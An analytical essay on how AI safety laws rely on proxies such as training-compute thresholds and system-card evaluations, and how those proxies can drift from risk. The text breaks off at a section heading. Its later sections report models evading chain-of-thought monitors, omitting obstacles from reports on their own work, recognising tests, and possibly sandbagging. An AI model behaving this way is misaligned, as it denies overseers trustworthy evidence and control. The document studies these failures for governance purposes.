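# AI safety rules that measure inputs and paperwork, and whether they track the risk

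## What a safety rule can measure, and how a proxy parts from the risk

Inspectors can seldom measure the chance of harm directly, so legislators base safety rules on a proxy. A proxy is something easier to check that usually goes along with the risk, such as a pilot's hours on duty or the amount of computing power used to train an AI model. But a pilot who slept badly can be exhausted while well within the legal hours, and an AI model trained with less computing power than the legal threshold can still be able to help someone carry out a serious attack. In both cases the measurement is accurate, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

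Four often-discussed laws on advanced AI rely on proxies. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to document general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control in the most advanced ones, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those duties began in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law on the safety of frontier models (those at or near the most capable of their time), has applied since January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025)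 lists published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting as its core. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and in November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). On July 6, 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework and audit duties a year later.

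### The risk that the law has in view

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people has the same expected number of deaths as an accident that is certain to kill one person. Few regulators would treat the two alike, and the AI laws above focus on rare, very large harms.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a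 cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) contains the same definition, and the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, a version that predates the signed law, uses the same casualty and damage thresholds.

The definition uses numbers for severity but only two adjectives for probability, so a developer can work out whether a feared event would be large enough to count, but not how likely it has to be. The single-incident condition also excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model contributed to a hundred unrelated thefts of $50 million each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single theft would reach the threshold.

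European law also covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. This matters for judging any proxy, because a measurement could track the chance of a biological attack fairly well and have almost no relation to the chance of a rights violation.

### Where a rule can act, and what it can demand

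A safety rule can apply at several points between a company's decisions and an injury. It can regulate inputs, such as hours worked or training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). It can regulate the process, for example by requiring a written risk assessment. It can also apply to test results, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill, or to harm itself, through liability for damage. Measurements closer to the harm tend to track the risk better, but they come later. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, whereas a casualty count measures harm almost perfectly but comes too late to protect the people counted.

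Convenience weighs heavily in the choice of a proxy. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also consider thresholds in other laws and comments from interested parties. These are sensible criteria for a proxy, but they don't include how closely the definition tracks danger, although the department must also review recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe the same preference in US export controls on AI chips, where officials could count chips and operations but could not easily measure a buyer's intent or the setting in which a system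 would run.

Rules also differ in what they require of a firm. A prescriptive rule fixes a specific action or limit, such as a maximum number of hours on duty. An outcome-based, or performance-based, rule sets a result and lets the firm choose how to reach it. For example, a car's brakes must pass a standard braking test, whatever technology they use. A management-based rule requires a firm to write, follow and review its own plan for controlling a risk. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A combined, or hybrid, regime uses at least two of these kinds of rule.

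In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that management-based rules suit AI best. A prescriptive rule works only if the regulator knows in advance which actions are safe, which requires a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI systems vary in design, training data and use, and they change quickly. Uniform performance tests face the same difficulty. They accept that the ordinary braking test works for an AI-assisted brake, but a general-purpose model has no single job on which to test it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

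The argument against fixed rules seems strong to the extent that regulators know less than developers, but it doesn't remove the need for a proxy. An inspector who enforces a management-based rule still has to check something, and the easiest things to check are that a plan exists and that the firm's records match it. Coglianese and Crum's own comparison of such rules to a leash partly supports this point, since a leash protects passers-by only while someone keeps a firm grip on the handle.

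### Triggers and standards

Legislators use proxies in two ways, and many disputes about AI thresholds come from confusing them. A proxy can be a trigger, where crossing a threshold brings closer scrutiny or extra duties, or a standard, where meeting the threshold is what the law counts as safe enough. Limits on pilots' hours are a standard because they determine whether a flight is lawful. The compute figure in SB 53 (10^26 operations) is a trigger. A developer that exceeds it must publish certain documents and report certain incidents, but the statute doesn't forbid any model because of its size.

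A trigger can therefore track the risk more loosely, provided that something more accurate follows it. That a large model may be harmless is a weak objection to a trigger, because the mistake leads only to some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious. Where a law places no duties on those models, nobody has to examine them, and the trigger becomes in effect the standard they are held to. California's legislature recognised this problem in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The EU already has a partial remedy, because its thresholds are lower and, as CSIS notes, its regulators can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

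A trigger can also become a goal in itself over time. Gupta and Reddie claim that this happened in US policy, where "the proxy of compute steadily became the objective". They argue that officials never defined the harm they wanted to prevent, so evidence about harm could not justify keeping a threshold. The Commerce Department issued a broad set of compute-based export rules in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy rather than any finding about weapons. This is decent evidence about export controls, but it applies less well to SB 53, which defines the harm in some detail.

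A false negative is a dangerous case that the proxy classifies as safe, and a false positive is a harmless case that it classifies as dangerous. Which cases count as mistakes depends on the risk the rule is meant to address. Gupta and Reddie point to military models in Ukraine that run on modest hardware and have roughly a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the smallest language models. A compute threshold would miss these models, which is a false negative if the policy is meant to cover AI weapons in general. It is not a false negative for SB 53, which covers only general-purpose models.

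### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people know they will be judged by it. The researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind it (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and only the last requires anyone to game the rule.

The regressional failure follows from imperfect correlation alone. Suppose that a proxy and a risk correlate at 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, and measure both in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above or below their averages. If the relation is a straight line, then

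expected risk = 0.8 × proxy

and a case that stands 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy is on average only 1.6 above on the risk. Part of what made its reading extreme was something other than danger.

The consequences for a legal threshold are larger than the drop from 2 to 1.6 might suggest. Suppose that the proxy and the risk both follow a bell curve, and that a case is dangerous if its risk is more than 2 standard deviations above average. Cases with a proxy reading of exactly 2 then have risks that scatter around 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so only about a quarter of them are dangerous. If the legal line is also at 2, it misses about 57% of all dangerous cases. Lowering the line to 1 cuts the missed share to about 8%, but it also raises the share of all cases caught from 2% to 16%, with between six and seven false positives for every dangerous case. That may be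 acceptable if the rule only triggers a quick second look, but it would be a serious problem if the rule bans everything above the line. A correlation of 0.8 is also strong, and nobody has established that any proxy in the AI laws does as well.

Extremal failure occurs when a relation that holds across ordinary cases breaks down outside them. Research on scaling found that language models improve fairly predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. As Gupta and Reddie recount, other researchers reported abilities that appear in large models but not in smaller ones, and that are hard to predict by extending the trend. If dangerous abilities arrive in this way, a proxy calibrated on earlier models could be badly wrong about the next one. Laws on frontier models are especially prone to this failure because they apply where there are the fewest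 past cases.

A proxy can also correlate with the risk without causing it. Careful companies may well write longer safety plans, but requiring longer plans does not make a careless company careful. Coglianese and Crum give a clearer example from discrimination. A regulator could ban developers from using race as a variable, but a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race. The ban would change the data an inspector sees without reducing the discrimination. Coglianese and Crum add that such a blunt rule can backfire if it stops developers from finding and correcting unintended discrimination in their models.

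A firm can deliberately game a rule by exploiting this gap between proxy and cause. In the earlier case, the reading was 2 and the expected risk was 1.6. If the firm lowers the reading to 1 without changing anything that affects the danger, a regulator who relies on the old relation will expect a risk of 0.8, but the true expected risk will still be 1.6.

The damage depends on who games the rule. If every firm lowered its reading by the same amount, the correlation would stay at 0.8, and the regulator could fix the rule by lowering the threshold by that amount. But firms differ in how much they can and will lower their readings. If their adjustments have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to the risk, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, and moving the threshold cannot restore it. The problem is probably worse in practice, because firms just above the threshold gain the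 most from a lower reading. Their readings would then cluster just below it, among those of harmless cases already there.

Drafters can close some of these routes in advance. SB 53 counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications towards a model's total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing part of the training afterwards. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That prohibition can catch a developer that misreports its risks, but not one that redesigns its training to stay below the threshold and truthfully reports the lower figure.

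## Training-compute thresholds

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. Lawmakers usually measure the computation this takes, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26.

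### Counting the operations

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text that is typically a short word or part of a longer one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that processing the token takes about two of these operations and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

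A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this size. For that model, Erben and colleagues found that the short formula (3.8 × 10^25) and a detailed calculation (4.06 × 10^25) differ by only about 6%.

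DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only active parameters do any arithmetic, so the estimate is

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold and about 3% of California's. If regulators counted all 671 billion parameters, the figure would be about 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. Counting only active parameters is right if the aim is to measure arithmetic, but it means a very large model can have a modest compute figure.

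A second method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reach. Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations in about 67 days. Erben and colleagues say the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. They recommend that regulators require both figures so that each can be checked against the other.

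### What happens above each threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The July 2026 amendments left the 10^25 figure unchanged (law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

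The threshold mostly determines who has to produce the evidence. The presumption for models above it is rebuttable. With its notification, a provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify doing so under the criteria in an annex to the Act, and the provider can ask for a reassessment six months later.

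Under California's SB 53, a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about certain serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law has no procedure for a company to rebut its classification.

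The provider of the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have all the systemic-risk duties in Europe and none under SB 53. DeepSeek-V3 falls below both thresholds.

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defence of these thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the most suitable measure for deciding which models to examine more closely. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, because a large training run needs a detailed budget. A cloud company can confirm roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing alone costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, so a threshold mostly spares start-ups and universities.

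There is fairly good evidence that training compute is related to a model's general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers disclose little. When it tried the method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to be useful when training runs differ by factors of thousands. But Epoch AI fitted the relation only to models of roughly similar efficiency, and the method still overestimated the compute of DeepSeek-V2, an earlier DeepSeek model, by a factor of 4.6. Erben and colleagues say that compute does not reliably predict performance on single tasks, as opposed to averages over many.

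Compute's link to danger is weaker still. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, prediction correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and each stage depended only on the one before, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. In the earlier bell-curve example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.51 would raise the share of dangerous cases missed from about 57% to about 82%. Nobody has measured these correlations, so the figures only illustrate how quickly accuracy can fall along a chain.

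Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", so they think it should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notification and testing. The test results should then determine which safeguards a developer needs. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such risk. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

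Outside checking of training-compute figures is more a possibility than current practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU and US regimes relied on developers' self-reported figures and that neither had an independent technical means of verifying them.

### What the count leaves out

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that many techniques greatly improve a model but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP". *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer by the AI company Cohere, draws on her paper. It argues that factors other than compute affect capability and, separately, that factors other than capability affect risk. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects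 on legal grounds that relying on a single number departs from the technology-neutral approach of the original AI Act proposal.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, want to keep the thresholds but repair them. They examine four techniques that raise capability without a matching rise in the compute counted toward a threshold. Their estimates of the compute saved are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

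Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, is the easiest to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that US rules count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. SB 53 and a recital of the AI Act already count it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler had advised against counting it, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the compute for initial training. That reason is now weaker. By 2025, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later training stages.

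Compute is harder to count when a developer uses distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a large "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in such ways can cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and they suggest that regulators allow for this saving when they calculate a reused model's total. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses during the new model's training, but not the compute used to create the teacher. The rule from Erben and colleagues is easier to apply, but it could let a distilled model be about as capable as one above the threshold with only a tenth of the official compute.

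A developer can also expand a small trained model into a larger one instead of training from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. If a developer merges ten finished models that each took 10^25 FLOP, regulators could add the figures and count 10^26, or take the largest and count 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend taking the largest for simplicity, but accept that regulators may have to reconsider if developers exploit the rule.

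Extra computing at the time of use is the most serious gap, because no accounting rule for training can close it. A model can produce a better answer if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less computing in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. The high cost per answer limits mass use, but it may not deter someone who needs only a few very good answers.

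Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take into account the computing done when a model is used, but the user often decides how much to use, and may do so long after the developer has filed its figures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed 20 ways to govern models during use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

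Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this, noting that for a given training method, a developer that cuts compute gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. This is true, but developers also have strong commercial reasons to find better methods. When they do, the threshold misses capable models even if nobody is trying to evade it.

### How fast a fixed number drifts

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

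t = log 10 / log r

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years. A capability that once took 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, would then take only 10^25, the EU's.

A threefold yearly fall is close to the main published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The paper's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which means a tenfold fall takes between 1.4 and 3.9 years. The paper measured how well models up to 2023 predicted text, so the rate for dangerous skills in today's models could be quite different.

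Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That estimate covers the money spent to obtain answers, which also depends on chip prices and on how cheaply companies can run their models, so using it in the formula would wrongly shorten the 2.1 years to about 11 months.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would then match one that needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, one of the most capable models at that time.

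The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. A fixed threshold therefore catches more and more models that are far behind the frontier, while the models just below it become more capable. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the models that are far behind, but the models just below it would then be even more capable.

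### Which models the thresholds catch

In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Two models exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26.

The numbers have probably grown a good deal since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range roughly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement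 powers began. Without more hiring, that forecast would mean about three to nine models per staff member.

The threshold also sorts models only loosely by ability. The mid-2025 list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model at almost exactly 10^25 FLOP, but not DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported performance comparable to that of leading closed models. By the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, DeepSeek-V3 was arguably a false negative when it came out, though its benchmark scores do not establish whether it was dangerous.

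Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest test for compute thresholds. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, three months of progress reduce it by only about a quarter. So if the model's developer, Moonshot AI, worked about as efficiently as the closed laboratories, the model is probably above both the EU and California thresholds. But an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives only 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even a successor trained with ten times as much compute would exceed only the EU threshold. Capability scores alone cannot show which thresholds K3.1 Pro exceeds.

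When a compute threshold misses a dangerous model, the miss matters more if the model is open-source. The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the main documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider of an open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore avoid both the extra duties for systemic-risk models and much of the ordinary paperwork, and cannot recall the model if someone later finds a dangerous capability in it.

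### Changing the number, the test or the target

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. Erben, Heim and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also describe a threshold that adjusts automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and only six models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list would have exceeded it.

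A threshold that rises over time is a sensible way to watch for new dangers, which will probably appear first in the largest models. It does little about a known danger that has become cheap to reproduce. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP turned out to give real help with a biological weapon, a rising threshold would exempt later models with the same ability just as more developers became able to build them.

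Lawmakers could instead define the threshold by performance. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the final version dropped this wording in favour of compute and cost. The draft would have dealt with drift directly, but a developer could not have been sure before training whether the law applied. Capability tests after training track the risk more closely, though Heim and Koessler warn that they are costly and easier to game. Lawmakers who use these tests as a second stage must still decide which models below the compute threshold to test.

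*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed a third option, which is to regulate large developers as companies, with a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. A company's duties would then cover its distilled models and its heavy use of computing after training, with no need to attribute every operation to a particular model.

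California's $500 million test only partly follows this approach, because a developer must also meet the compute threshold. The test exempts smaller frontier developers from the heaviest duties, but it does not extend them to a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26. It also measures sales, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold little would escape the framework requirement. Covering any company that meets either test would catch the rich company, but also every large bank or retailer that trains a small model of its own. A test based on AI spending would leave out most of those banks and retailers. It would still miss a small firm that cheaply distils a capable model, and regulators could reach that firm only if they had the power to designate individual models, as the Commission does.

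## Documented evaluations

Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds only to pick out models for testing, and the test results to determine the safeguards. This approach relies heavily on the tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. Developers report the results in a system card, the document they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Some of this reporting is now required by law.

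A test score is a more direct measure of the danger than a compute figure, but it is still a proxy and is less standardised. Teams that test a model's hacking skill may get different results because they will choose different tasks, tools and scoring rules, whereas engineers who count its training operations should get similar answers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested.

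### One evaluation from start to document

OpenAI's cybersecurity testing of GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a useful example because the results were alarming and the company published them.

Evaluators first choose which threats to test for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a later version of the model, has three categories of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. These only partly match the risks in California's SB 53, which also include nuclear and radiological weapons. The card has no separate category for those. Readers learn how the model did on the dangers OpenAI chose to track, but much less about others.

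In the ExploitBench test, a model is given known software flaws and has to develop working attacks that use them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100%, but a perfect score can't distinguish a model that only just solves every task from one that could do far more. OpenAI also worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These flaws had become public more recently. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far less text. It also found two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about and used them in an attack.

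Those two flaws are probably the most convincing evidence in the exercise, because the training data could not have contained a published solution to either. But V8 is a single piece of software, so success there is fairly weak evidence of success against, for example, the control systems of a power station, or at the other things a criminal has to do, such as choosing a victim and staying hidden.

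Testers have to bring out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI ran these tests under a special access arrangement, Daybreak Blue, and stated that the results don't reflect the default version. That was the right choice for measuring what the model can do, but the results don't show what the default version will agree to do for an ordinary user, and a regulator needs to know both.

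After scoring, the developer compares the results with a threshold in its safety framework, its published account of how it will assess and control severe risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) put Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No percentage on ExploitBench corresponds to "many well-protected systems". OpenAI also used expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and operating system, but the rating still required judgement. Outsiders can read the scores and the verdict, but they can't work out one from the other. This would matter a great deal if a company with similar scores had put its model just below the threshold, but it matters less here because OpenAI chose the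 verdict that required stronger protections.

The write-up can also change after release. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, changing the section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI clarified which tests it had constructed after training, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A public change log is good practice, but people who decided whether to use the model in its first week did so without the clarification. An official checking only that a card existed would have passed both versions.

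### Tests that understate ability

A reassuring system card depends on proof that a model can't do something. That is much harder to prove than that the model can, which can take only one success.

The way testers count refusals can change whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 biology tasks, refuses 25 and fails 15. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures, 80% if they are left out, and 85% if they count as successes. With a threshold of 70%, the same behaviour falls below the line under the first method and above it under the other two. For biological tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper bound, which is sensible if the worry is that someone will steal the model or talk it out of refusing.

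Testers can do better if the developer gives them a version with the safeguards removed. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, had such a version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the most consequential finding in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came from another variant. In that variant, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters but left the model's refusal training in place. An early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the ordinary product would have missed the weakness. SecureBio got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

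The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds only 5% of the time looks weak in a test with one attempt per task. With 50 attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 92%. This helps an attacker who can easily tell which attempt worked, as is usually possible with a software exploit. It helps much less with a biological weapon, where checking each answer might take weeks of laboratory work.

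Small tests add further uncertainty. A model that fails all 20 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 14% on similar tasks, by the usual 95% standard. Combined with the formula above, this result falls far short of showing that the model can't do the job.

### What an average hides

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly, which doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question correctly again. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other makes its errors at random. If testers count a question as correct only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, the model with fixed errors still scores 97%, but the model with random errors scores 0.97^5, or about 86%. A single-try average would rate them equally, although anyone relying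 on the model with random errors could get a wrong answer to any question.

The purpose of a test determines whether a model's best performance or its consistency matters more. An attacker who can try repeatedly benefits from the model's best performance, while a safeguard has to work every time. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each try is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. A model card that reports "99% refusal" is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the safeguard almost always stops attackers.

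### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they can look for it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the GPT-6.2 card in detail. According to the card's highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

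OpenAI's observations don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved better because it recognised a test, or that it hid any dangerous ability. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested, and he worries that models may deliberately underperform on biology tests. Both worries are reasonable, but the observations don't demonstrate either.

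Similar evaluation scores are less informative when a model recognises tests more often. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of test runs, the evaluation will find misbehaviour in 7% of them. If a later version recognises 80%, the figure falls to 2%. The system card would then show a large improvement even though the model's conduct in real use hadn't changed. Nobody knows whether anything like this has happened with the Astra models, and the published scores alone can't rule it out.

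A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its written reasoning. *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions*, an article by the software company remio, describes the system card Anthropic published in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. By its account, Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model and found signs that it was aware of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, including cases where it wrote nothing about it. Counting only written remarks would have given a lower figure.

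### Who chooses the wording

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the company that sells the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. When outsiders get private access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

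METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has been unusually open about the terms of its evaluations. For its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review of how Anthropic handles the risk of misbehaving models, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

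That counts in Anthropic's favour, but a right of veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it. It can also affect which reviews the public sees, since a vetoed review would leave no public record.

### What METR found at Anthropic

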